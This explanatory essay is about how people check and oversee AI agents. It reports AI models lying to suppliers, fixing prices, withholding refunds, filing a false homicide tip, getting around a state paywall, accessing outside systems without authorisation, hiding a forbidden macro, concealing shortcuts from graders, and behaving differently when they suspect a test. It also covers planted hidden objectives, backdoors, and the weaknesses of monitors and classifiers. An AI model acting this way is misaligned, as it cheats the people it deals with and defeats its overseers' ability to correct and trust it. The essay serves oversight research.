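*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a 1990s project in which researchers trained several models on past pneumonia patients to predict who would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. A neural network did best. Given one patient who had died and one who had survived, it rated the one who died as the higher risk about 86 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for logistic regression, a simple formula that adds up a weight for each fact about the patient. Another model produced rules that people could read, one of which was that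 patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

The pattern in the records was real. Doctors knew that pneumonia is especially dangerous for people with asthma, so they generally sent these patients straight to intensive care. The care worked so well that patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients.

A hypothetical example shows why accuracy on past records could not reveal the danger. Suppose that 5 of every 100 asthma patients die with intensive care, but 20 would die at home. Researchers normally test a model on patients set aside from the same records. Those patients also received intensive care, so 5 per cent of them died too, and a model that predicts 5 per cent looks perfect. A model that predicted 20 per cent would score worse, although it would be right about the patients the hospital was thinking of sending home. More records of the same kind would increase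 confidence in the 5 per cent prediction without revealing the risk at home.

The readable rule exposed the problem because any doctor could see that it was absurd. The team decided against using the neural network on patients. Caruana and colleagues explain that the team could have corrected the mistake about asthma, but worried that the network might have learned other patterns like it that nobody knew to look for. The readable rule came from a different model, so it did not show how the network worked, but it did show a problem with using these records for this purpose, whichever model learned from them.

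Caruana and colleagues built their own model by giving most facts about a patient a separate curve, showing how each affects the predicted risk, and adding the curves up. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps because those patients also get treated quickly. A doctor can delete or redraw curves like these. The model was slightly more accurate than a random forest, a standard method that is much harder to interpret.

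Someone reading the model can see that it wrongly treats asthma as protective, and can correct this by deleting the asthma curve. But they still won't know how dangerous it would be to send an asthma patient home. They can't estimate that from the records, because doctors hardly ever did it.

### Tested accuracy or readable models

In 2019 the philosopher Alex London and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin published opposing views on what medicine should demand of AI models. London's *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* argues that when people understand causes poorly, explaining a result can matter less than producing it and confirming that it is accurate. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully know why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. They rely on these drugs because patients who took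 them did better.

Explanations can also mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often came before sudden death. The reasoning was sensible, and the drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats. But in a trial of about 1,500 patients, 63 of those taking one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of those taking a placebo.

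In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, Rudin objects to the common practice of building a second, simpler model to explain a black box model. If the second model matched the original in every case, the original would be unnecessary, and if it doesn't, it is sometimes wrong about what the original did. She argues for using interpretable models instead, meaning models that people can read from the start. This is different from examining the internals of a large language model after training.

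She also denies that readable models have to be less accurate, at least where each piece of data has a clear meaning, such as a person's age. One of her example models predicts that someone will be arrested again within two years if the person has more than three earlier offences, is a man aged 18 to 20, or is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, a secret commercial formula that American courts have used, which may draw on more than 130 facts.

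London and Rudin disagree less than their titles suggest, because a person could reject after-the-fact explanations and still insist on testing. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) do both in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*. They distinguish trust, which is psychological confidence, from reliance, which rests on consistent performance and outputs people can verify, and they want experts to certify systems by testing them.

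The hurricane model fits London's argument well. Forecasters can read the equations in a physics-based model, but DeepMind's model has a better record of predicting tracks. They can run both and examine a storm more closely when the two disagree. The MASAI mammography trial also supports London's argument. Rudin's claim about accuracy is much harder to apply to a mammogram, where a single pixel means nothing by itself.

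The pneumonia case supports Rudin, since the readable model was safer and no less accurate. It is less of a problem for London than it first appears, because he wants developers to validate a system for the particular job it will do, and nobody had tested the neural network on deciding who could safely go home. But his approach depends on someone noticing that the test on past records does not match the job, and in this case people noticed because one model was readable.

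They might also have found the problem without a readable model. A researcher can give the network the same patient twice, once with asthma and once without, and see which gets the higher risk. The pneumonia data had only 46 facts per patient, so a computer could try changing each one in seconds, and all 1,035 pairs soon after. This test checks only the model's outputs, but against medical knowledge instead of past outcomes. A doctor still has to recognise a strange result. She would spot the asthma one immediately, but might accept the one about chest pain.

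A successful model can also make its own record misleading. Suppose a hospital adopts a model that correctly gives each of 100 patients a 20 per cent risk of dying if sent home. Doctors send them all to intensive care instead, and only 5 die. The model now appears to have overstated the risk fourfold, and if a developer retrains it on these records, it will rate such patients as safe. Under London's rule, the hospital would need to test the retrained model before using it to send anyone home, but a randomised trial would mean withholding intensive care from patients doctors believe are in danger. With a readable model, the developer could at least see that a condition that used to raise the predicted risk now lowered it.

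## Effects that a check of the result does not cover

A check can measure the result exactly and still miss the damage an agent did on the way to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an extreme case in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a thought experiment from 2007. Someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building has an "Outcome Pump", a device that keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome occurs. It doesn't take instructions in English, so they show it a photo of her and set it to favour futures in which she is farther from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, and the device correctly measures that she is farther away.

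If explosions are forbidden, she falls from a second-storey window on the next attempt and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky argues that people never consider most of the terrible ways to get someone out of a building, so they don't rule them out. He concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." In a note from 2024, he adds that the device is not an AI and that the story is about how much information human values contain. A language model that has learned not to blow up buildings therefore doesn't refute him.

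The likelihood of the explosion depends on how strongly the device favours greater distance. Suppose the ordinary chance of a rescue is 1 in 10, and the chance of an explosion that throws her clear is 1 in a million. If the device accepts any future in which she is 100 metres away after twenty minutes, both outcomes qualify, and a rescue is still 100,000 times more likely. The explosion becomes more likely than a rescue only if the device favours the greater distance by a factor of more than 100,000. Asking for "far enough" is therefore much safer than asking for "as far as possible", even though both requests leave out the same things.

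The device also has a Regret Button, and it steers away from futures in which the user presses it. In the story, a burning beam crushes the user before they can reach the button. For halting programs, Christiano advised sending back anything one can't confirm, but sending back a result doesn't undo an explosion.

### A year of running a vending machine

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a benchmark from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems. In the benchmark, an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It orders stock, sets prices, pays daily fees and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. Its score is an exact measure, the final bank balance averaged over five runs.

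In another version, several agents compete. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports on a contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, set on a busy San Francisco street. The agents could email one another under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, which TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* calls a record.

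Claude Opus 5 also invented bids from rival suppliers and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. According to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, it broke 11 agreements, far more than the other models, and put threats in business emails. The score is the balance, with no deduction for any of this conduct, so a dollar kept by not refunding a stale sandwich adds as much as a dollar earned by choosing better stock.

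Earlier models did similar things. Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successes at the end of the year and put the savings at hundreds of dollars. The model also got a 40 per cent discount by telling a supplier that it was a loyal customer who ordered from nobody else, though it had bought from competitors and placed only one more order with that supplier. On a $1,000 order, that discount leaves $400 more in the bank whether or not it was obtained honestly. Futurism adds that the model steered rivals to expensive suppliers and denied it months later.

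The results for Claude Opus 4.8 do not show how much of the money came from this conduct. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found that the model kept only one of the earlier models' bad practices, price-fixing, which it did less often, and that it earned less. But the lower earnings may have little to do with honesty. The report also gives the model's memory as a possible cause. At its highest effort setting, the model wrote about five times as much reasoning as its predecessor, so it had to condense its record of events more than twice as often. It also did poorly on an unrelated benchmark.

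The improvement in conduct didn't last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a cheaper competitor and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock. In other Andon Labs business simulations, the model formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

These are simulations, and the models in the Opus 5 contest reportedly knew it, so the results can't show how often an agent would cheat real customers. A real owner would also eventually bear some of the cost, because cheated customers stop buying and regulators fine cartels, and a balance taken after three years might include those losses. It would never count the extra money people paid for water because of a cartel as a loss, because that money went to the owner.

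Andon Labs could see the conduct without any interpretability, because the agents put it in emails, notes and written reasoning.

### Why the unmeasured part suffers

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, explain why paying for the measured part of a job can harm the rest. An employee has limited attention, so if the employer rewards only the tasks she can measure, the employee takes attention away from the others. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores has less reason to spend time on anything the test leaves out.

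Suppose an employee can work up to ten hours a day, divided between selling, which his employer can measure, and serving customers, which she can't. The day's value is the hours of selling multiplied by the hours of service, because neither is much use without the other. On a fixed wage, the employee works eight hours and splits them evenly, as his employer asked, so the day is worth 4 × 4 = 16. With a bonus for sales, he works all ten hours but spends them all selling, so the day is worth 10 × 0 = 0. Holmström and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be the better contract even when the employer can measure one task perfectly.

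Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a system that keeps improving a score which covers only some of the things people value. Here is how that could go with the same ten hours:

| Stage | Selling (measured) | Service (unmeasured) | Worth to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, six hours idle | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Idle hours go to selling | 8 | 2 | 16 |
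| One hour moves from service | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| All hours go to selling | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The score keeps rising, but the owner gains only until the idle hours are used up, and loses after that. The sales figures don't show when this change happens. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under their assumptions, continued optimisation pushes everything the score omits to its lowest possible level.

Holmström and Milgrom's main assumption is that the things people value compete for the same resources. AI agents may avoid part of the problem these economists describe, because an owner who is short of attention can run another copy to answer complaints. But refunds come out of the balance that the score measures, so more computing power doesn't make them cheaper. Reward hacking in training has a similar cause, but an agent with profit as its goal can neglect customers in a single run, without any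 training on the benchmark.

The size of the harm also depends on my choice to multiply the hours in the example. If the day's value were the hours of selling plus the hours of service, moving an hour from one to the other would not harm the owner.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

A shop owner who finds unpaid refunds in December can usually still pay them. Some effects cannot be corrected later, and for those the timing of the check matters.

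Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several cases in which Claude did things on real websites that it should not have. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they didn't mention forms in general.

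On 18 July the model reached a page with a form for tips about an unsolved murder. It wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

Anthropic discovered this on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 or 8 October (accounts differ). The police called the delay "unacceptable". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they had been unaware of the tip and found it in the spam when they looked for it. Nobody had forwarded it to an investigator.

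Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone. The model's intent matters for predicting what it will do elsewhere, but would have made no difference to a detective who spent a day on the tip or to the victim's family.

In another case the result was fine. Claude was collecting public data for an internal statistics project and needed Georgia vote counts, which the state provides for a fee. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Confirms Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall to Access Vote Count Data* (2026) reports that the model obtained an access token through an old version of a state website and got the figures without paying. Nobody had asked it to do this. Anthropic says the model reached no individual voter records. Comparing every number with the official count would not have revealed the problem, because the figures are the same whether or not anyone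 pays for them.

Anthropic calls most of the behaviour in its report "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping. The paywall case fits that description. The police form case fits less well, because the written instructions had not ruled out that route.

### Before the effect or after it

The feedback delay in Catalini, Hui and Wu's cost formula was close to zero for the tip, because anyone who read the log on 18 July could have seen that the model had invented a witness. The invention went unnoticed for 72 days because either nobody checked the log or whatever check was made missed it.

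A check made after an effect has occurred can still prevent later ones. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic's tests also sent 20 visa applications through a real US State Department website, one in May and 19 in August. A reviewer who caught the first within a few weeks could have prevented the other 19, but preventing all 20 would have required a check before submission.

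None of the applications had been processed when someone discovered them, so officials could presumably discard them easily. The same was true of the tip while it was in the spam folder. How long each effect stayed reversible depended on what the recipients did, which Anthropic did not control. The only check before the tip could affect an investigation was the police website's own spam filter.

So it is risky to label an action "reversible" in advance. Submitting a form to a website takes the same few steps whether the form is a restaurant survey or a witness statement. With the vote counts, the state can still collect its fee, but the model's user has already seen the figures, and that can't be undone. This hardly matters for public totals, but it would matter a great deal for medical records.

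### Trial runs in a copy

A principal can have the agent do the job in a copy of the environment and examine everything that changed before letting it act on the real one. This adds fairly little specification, because she reviews the changes instead of listing every forbidden effect in advance. She still has to decide what goes into the copy and which changes to look for. A copy of the clinic's timetable software would show every shift the agent altered. It would show that the agent had read the nurses' medical files only if someone had included those files and set up a log of who opened them.

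Vending-Bench is a trial run of this kind. It showed that several models lie to suppliers, and it did so before anyone gave those models a real shop based on their balances. Its weakness is that an agent may behave differently when it can tell that the customers aren't real.

The copy also has to be isolated from real systems. According to Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, the visa applications went to the real site after practice environments failed to load. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more serious cases, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The test instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a faulty setting had left it connected to the open internet.

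Finding out afterwards how often this had happened took much more work than blocking the internet connection beforehand, which would have needed one rule. Anthropic's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no further cases as severe.

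### Limited permissions

That rule is a permission, which restricts what an agent can do regardless of its goals. Holmström and Milgrom similarly recommend that the harder an employee's work is to measure, the more the employer should restrict what else the employee may do on the job. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a system can safely pursue an incomplete score if it leaves everything outside the score unchanged. But a designer would need to know what those other things are to preserve them, which brings back much of the original difficulty of specifying the task.

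In practice, permissions are cruder and therefore shorter. The rule "read pages but send nothing" would have stopped both the tip and the visa applications if software outside the model had enforced it. The bans that Claude Haiku 4.5 received were only instructions, and they named particular actions and left the rest open. A list of allowed actions works better because it forbids anything its writer forgot. Its length depends on how many tools the agent has, not on how many things the principal values.

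A read-only rule would have kept the model from doing its job, which was to carry out tasks on web pages. Many harmless tasks, such as typing a word into a search box, involve sending something. The rule also wouldn't have protected Georgia's fee, since the model was only trying to read the data. Someone would have had to add that the agent may use only data that is free or paid for. A vending agent is even harder to restrict, because it has to write to suppliers, and permission to email them would also let it lie to them.

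Anthropic has relied heavily on restrictions since the incidents. It turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring works. It is also moving its internal agents to centrally managed systems with stronger containment. It is changing how it trains its models too, but accepts that training alone is not yet enough.

### Approval before irreversible steps

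The last remedy is to let the agent work freely until it is about to do something irreversible, and then have it wait for a person's approval. The principal has to say which steps are irreversible, but not what would make each one acceptable, because she decides that when she sees it. For the clinic timetable, this might mean one approval a month, just before the agent sends the shifts to the nurses' phones.

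When an agent takes thousands of steps, software has to choose which ones a person sees. In August, Anthropic described a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a human. By its October report, Anthropic had built more tools, and in tests they blocked every case described in that report. Passing this test is necessary but easy, because the developers already knew what those cases looked like.

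A classifier can also raise more alarms than a person can review carefully. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, and that the classifier catches 95 per cent of harmful actions but wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. Out of a million actions, it flags 95 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so about one alarm in 106 is real. A reviewer who has just dismissed a hundred false alarms may well dismiss a real one too, as Anthropic's reviewers did with warnings about flawed training environments. Flagging fewer actions would reduce the number of false alarms but let more harmful actions through.

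Approval works best when the danger is visible in the step being approved. Anyone at Anthropic who had seen the police form before it was sent would surely have stopped it. But an email that mentions "a competing distributor quoting lower" looks like ordinary bargaining. The shop owner would have to search the agent's inbox for the other quote to find out that the claim is a lie, and she benefits from cheaper stock if she doesn't check.

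## Finding hidden objectives with and without access to a model's internals

A shop owner who reads every email her AI agent drafts can stop the bad ones before they go out, but she learns little about what the agent will write to a new supplier next year. To predict that, she would have to know something about the agent itself. This is hardest to learn when the agent has a hidden objective, a goal that it acts on but does not reveal even when asked.

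A good check can miss a hidden objective if more than one result would pass. Suppose twenty timetables would satisfy the clinic manager, and her scheduling agent secretly favours one nurse. Every month it can pick the timetable that gives this nurse the best weekends. Each timetable deserves to pass when judged individually, so she would notice the favouritism only by comparing a year of timetables or by examining the agent. Freivalds' check doesn't leave the agent this choice, because only one matrix is the right product.

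### A model trained to please its graders

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective so that others could try to find it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of that model based on Claude Haiku 3.5. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a program that scores answers in place of a human rater. Haiku first learned from made-up documents about a research paper, supposedly from Oxford, that attributed 52 biases to all reward models, such as favoring recipes with chocolate and penalizing advice to see a doctor. Further training taught Haiku to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

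An omelette recipe with chocolate in it is obviously odd, but the recipe doesn't show why the chocolate is there. A developer who knew only about the chocolate might fix the recipes but not the medical advice, while one who knew that the model was trying to get high scores from reward models could predict other faults. Auditors therefore win this game only if they find the objective behind the odd behaviour.

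Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four human teams that investigated the original model found its objective. Four teams are too few to compare methods, and a team can investigate the model only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes replacing the teams with AI agents, which can start afresh as often as needed. A single agent found the objective in 13 per cent of its attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent. Anthropic had also used this model while developing the agents, so these rates may overstate how well they would do on other models. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were key to finding the objective.

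The agents' success probably came mostly from the training data. Their interpretability tool was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable "features", such as one for chocolate in recipes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's own data, including the made-up documents, and failed with one trained on data without those documents. They worry that the tool was mainly a roundabout way of searching for incriminating text.

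Their own experiments support this. Agents that could search only the early training data, which contained the made-up documents, often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once. Reading the model's internals gave these agents no further help. Agents that could search all the training data did worse because they expected the fault to come from the later stages and mostly looked there.

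A clinic that rents a scheduling agent cannot search the agent's training data. Even the developer may find nothing by searching it, since a bad objective could arise without any particular document causing it.

### Turning internal activity into sentences

While a language model processes text, its internal state at each point is a long list of numbers called an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built a tool, the natural language autoencoder, that describes activations in words. It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. One part writes a description of an activation. The other sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation from it. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate rebuild, which the researchers measure as

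1 − (average squared error of the rebuild) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation).

A score of 0 is no better than guessing the mean, and 1 is perfect. The versions in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A description can pass the rebuild check and still contain false claims. For a rhyme about a rabbit and a carrot, one description included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was nowhere in the text. A reader can catch this kind of invention by checking the text, but has no such check for an invented claim about what the model was planning. Deleting a true claim from a description usually damaged the rebuild more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. The researchers put more trust in general themes and in claims that recur at several neighbouring points.

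If optimised hard enough, the two parts might also develop a private code that passes the check but means nothing to a human reader. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the points in each description, paraphrased them and translated them into French. The rebuilds got only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that auditors without any training data found the hidden objective in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts when they used the new tool. Without it, they succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and ran the tool on the reply, and the tool's output described the behaviour as a known bias of reward models.

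This is much better evidence for interpretability than the earlier rounds of the game, because the auditors had no documents to find. They still failed about six times in seven, and their success depended on which layer of the model they read. The researchers read activations from a layer just before the middle, where earlier work had located the concept of reward-model bias. At a layer two-thirds of the way through, the tool identified individual biases but not the motive behind them. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would have to try several layers, with a separate tool for each. For a mid-sized open model, the main stage of training one tool took a day and a half on sixteen high-end processors.

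The method has also helped with a fault that nobody planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one such conversation, the descriptions of the model's internals mentioned Russian before the user had written anything that suggested it. This led the researchers to suspect the training data, where they found foreign-language questions that had been translated into English but paired with answers left in the original language.

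### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

A tool can look good by luck when it is tested on a single model with a single objective. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, using one of two methods. They report that the stricter method reduced confessions from about 51 to 2 per cent of answers for the document-trained models and from about 9 to 1 per cent for the conversation-trained models.

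The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model with a given set of tools and then made ten guesses. One correct guess counted as success.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Reads or alters internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with many automatic prompts | No | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with many automatic prompts | No | 53.2% |
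| Writing the start of the model's reply, with many automatic prompts | No | 51.6% |
| Pushing the model's internal state towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools only questioned the model. The effect of the five tools that used internals depended heavily on how the model had learned its behaviour. Among models with the milder training against confession, they raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on document-trained models and made almost no difference on conversation-trained models. They lowered success by 3 to 4 percentage points on models with the stricter training. Pushing models towards honesty did harm because the models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the auditor followed these false leads.

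The comparison is weaker evidence against interpretability than it appears in the table. The best tools came with a second AI model that wrote many varied prompts. Without that second model, they scored about 35 per cent, the same as conversation alone, partly because the auditor tended not to use them. In two-thirds of the runs where the auditor could have had the audited model continue plain text, it never did. The figures therefore measure the auditor's skill as well as the tools. Several of the tools that examine a model's internals also worked from 50 general prompts, which may never have touched on the subject of the model's hidden behaviour.

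The winning tool, which asks a model to continue plain text, had an advantage with the document-trained models because they had learned about their behaviour from that kind of text. It worked on more than 80 per cent of attempts with them. On the conversation-trained models with the stricter training, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve did worse. Nobody knows which group is more like a future model that hides something without being deliberately trained to.

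Results for individual behaviours varied even more. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. With conversation alone, the auditor identified this in 1 of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder, which showed features about regulation and government, raised that to 8, and a model trained to answer questions about activations raised it to 14. Access to internals therefore helped a lot, but it was not necessary, because two of the questioning tools reached 15 without it.

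Another behaviour was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic while treating everyone else normally. None of the tools for examining the model's internals helped. But when the auditor had the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor then introduced itself the same way and saw that the model treated it differently. It succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one model with this behaviour and 14 of 16 on another.

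Each of the 56 models had something to find, and the auditor was not penalised for nine wrong guesses. A company auditing a real model has to decide whether anything is wrong at all. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five models. A person working with an auditing agent identified the three that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and cleared the two harmless ones. The result is encouraging, but the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment. And by the reasoning used for hurricanes, a test with only two harmless models and no false alarms can't rule out a false-alarm rate of up to 78 per cent.

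Another weakness of *AuditBench* and the Marks game is that both use planted behaviours. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a paper on evaluating interpretability tools, warns that results with such behaviours vary with the training method and may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. Planting a behaviour through brief training can leave clear traces inside the model, so objectives that arise naturally may be harder to find there.

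### What testing in advance can miss

One *AuditBench* behaviour is inserting coded messages about AI welfare into the output, but only when the model believes it is producing training data for another AI. Ordinary use would never reveal this. Even a behaviour that any user could trigger can go unseen in thousands of test conversations if it is rare enough.

A model may also behave better when it suspects a test. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and wrote nothing about being tested, but the description of its activations included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Anthropic reports signs of such suspicion on 26 per cent of problems from SWE-bench Verified and in 16 per cent of tests for destructive actions while coding, compared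 with under 1 per cent of real conversations.

No one can directly check what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the signs varied as expected. In all eleven tests, rewriting the questions to sound like real requests made the signs less common or left them unchanged. This supports using the measurement to compare tests, but it doesn't show that Claude would have blackmailed anyone if it had thought the engineer was real.

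Someone who plants a behaviour deliberately can make it far harder to find. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest developer can hide a "backdoor" in a model so that no feasible amount of testing will reveal it. A backdoor is a change in behaviour that only a secret signal sets off. For example, the developer of a model that decides on loans could make it look for a digital signature hidden in small details of the application, such as the last digits of the amounts, and approve the loan if the signature is valid. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature, although anyone can verify one. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to set off the backdoor, which cryptographers believe is practically impossible.

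An inspector who could read the loan model's code would see the extra step. But for some simple kinds of neural network, Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to hide a backdoor in the random numbers used to build the network. An inspector given the complete network and its training data could not tell it from one without a backdoor in any reasonable time, provided that certain problems in cryptography are as hard as experts think. These networks are much simpler than a language model, and the proof assumes a developer who sets out to deceive, so it does not show that ordinary training produces anything similar.

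Both proofs are about finding a backdoor before it does harm, but checking each result doesn't require finding the backdoor. If a matrix-multiplying agent had one, Freivalds' check would catch the wrong product when the signal arrived, and the principal wouldn't need to know what the signal was. The bank can't check its loans this way, because a borrower may take years to default.

So the bank needs to predict whether the system will behave well on cases nobody has seen. Checking a result can settle only whether that result is right. Auditors can gather evidence for the prediction by questioning the model or reading its internals. A principal who can check every result exactly, and cares only about the results, doesn't need the prediction.

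### Reading the model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is much easier to read than activations, and it often shows things that the final answer doesn't. For example, GPT-5.2's reasoning showed it recalling a project's release notes while solving a task that was supposed to be new to it. But the reasoning is also an output, so training can change what a model writes there without changing what it does.

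Google found an example of this in a small training run that was not part of any product. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, explain that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally been applied to the model's written reasoning. During training, open talk of shortcuts, measured by how often terms related to cheating appeared, fell by 61 per cent, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

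Suppose the run began with 1,000 shortcuts. If the 26 per cent rise applies to the shortcuts themselves, the run ended with 1,260. The shortcuts the model didn't mention would have risen from 112 to about 459, and those it mentioned would have fallen from 888 to about 801. A developer who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have concluded that cheating had fallen by about a tenth, and one who counted suspicious words would have thought it had fallen by more than half.

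In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model went on mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely reason it stopped mentioning them when the grader could see its reasoning. One small run can't show how large the effect would be in a leading model, but the direction is unsurprising because the penalty discouraged mentioning shortcuts much more than taking them. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

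Written reasoning is therefore most useful to a principal when nobody has trained the model to make it look good. Even then, models differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at this than any current model, and that people didn't know this at its release because the test for it didn't yet exist.

A model's internals can sometimes reveal what its written reasoning leaves out. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, a kind of programming shorthand. It used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it hadn't. It wrote nothing about a grader, but descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a grader. Someone reading the script could have caught the forbidden macro without interpretability tools. The activations are evidence about whether the false line was a mistake or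 deliberate deception, which a developer would want to know before trusting the model with other work.

### How much to expect from interpretability

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for interpretability in 2025 because an honest model and one that has learned to seem honest may behave identically in every test a developer runs. He wants the equivalent of a brain scan that can reliably detect most problems, and set 2027 as the goal. Anthropic's best published result on its own auditing game in May 2026 was about one success in seven without training data, far short of that goal.

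*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes ARC's more ambitious plan to use facts about a model's learned algorithm to estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe, without first observing one. Testing would need far too many trials to estimate the rate of very rare failures. ARC calls its estimates "mechanistic", which roughly means that they never rely on the assumption that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen.

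ARC illustrates this with prime factors. A number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number, so 12 (2 × 2 × 3) scores −1. The task is to estimate the average score of all the numbers up to 2^30, about a billion. Suppose someone scores 1,000 of them and gets +1 for 520 and −1 for 480. Ordinary sampling divides the surplus of 40 by 1,000 and estimates 0.04, assuming the other numbers are similar. A mechanistic estimate starts by expecting an average of zero, because neither score should be more common, and treats each score as information about that number alone. It therefore divides the 40 by about a billion, which gives practically zero.

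If the starting assumption is wrong, the mechanistic estimate can be badly wrong too. ARC hopes that some structure always explains the error, and that researchers can find it and add it to the estimate. So far, its methods beat sampling at estimating the average output of simple networks with random weights. But trained models are full of structure, and ARC acknowledges in the post that it does not yet fully understand any non-trivial case of finding and using it.

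The post also accepts that inspecting a finished model could be hopeless in the worst case. Most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading it reveals only what it does, and a model's weights are a program. ARC proposes watching the model throughout training and recording each piece of structure as it appears. Only the developer could do that, so a clinic or a bank would have to take the developer's word for the result.

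ARC's plan would also require a specification, because estimating how often a model will do something unacceptable takes a mathematical definition of "unacceptable" that covers whatever the model might do. The post calls this the most neglected part of the programme. Principals check results because they face the same difficulty in writing a full specification.

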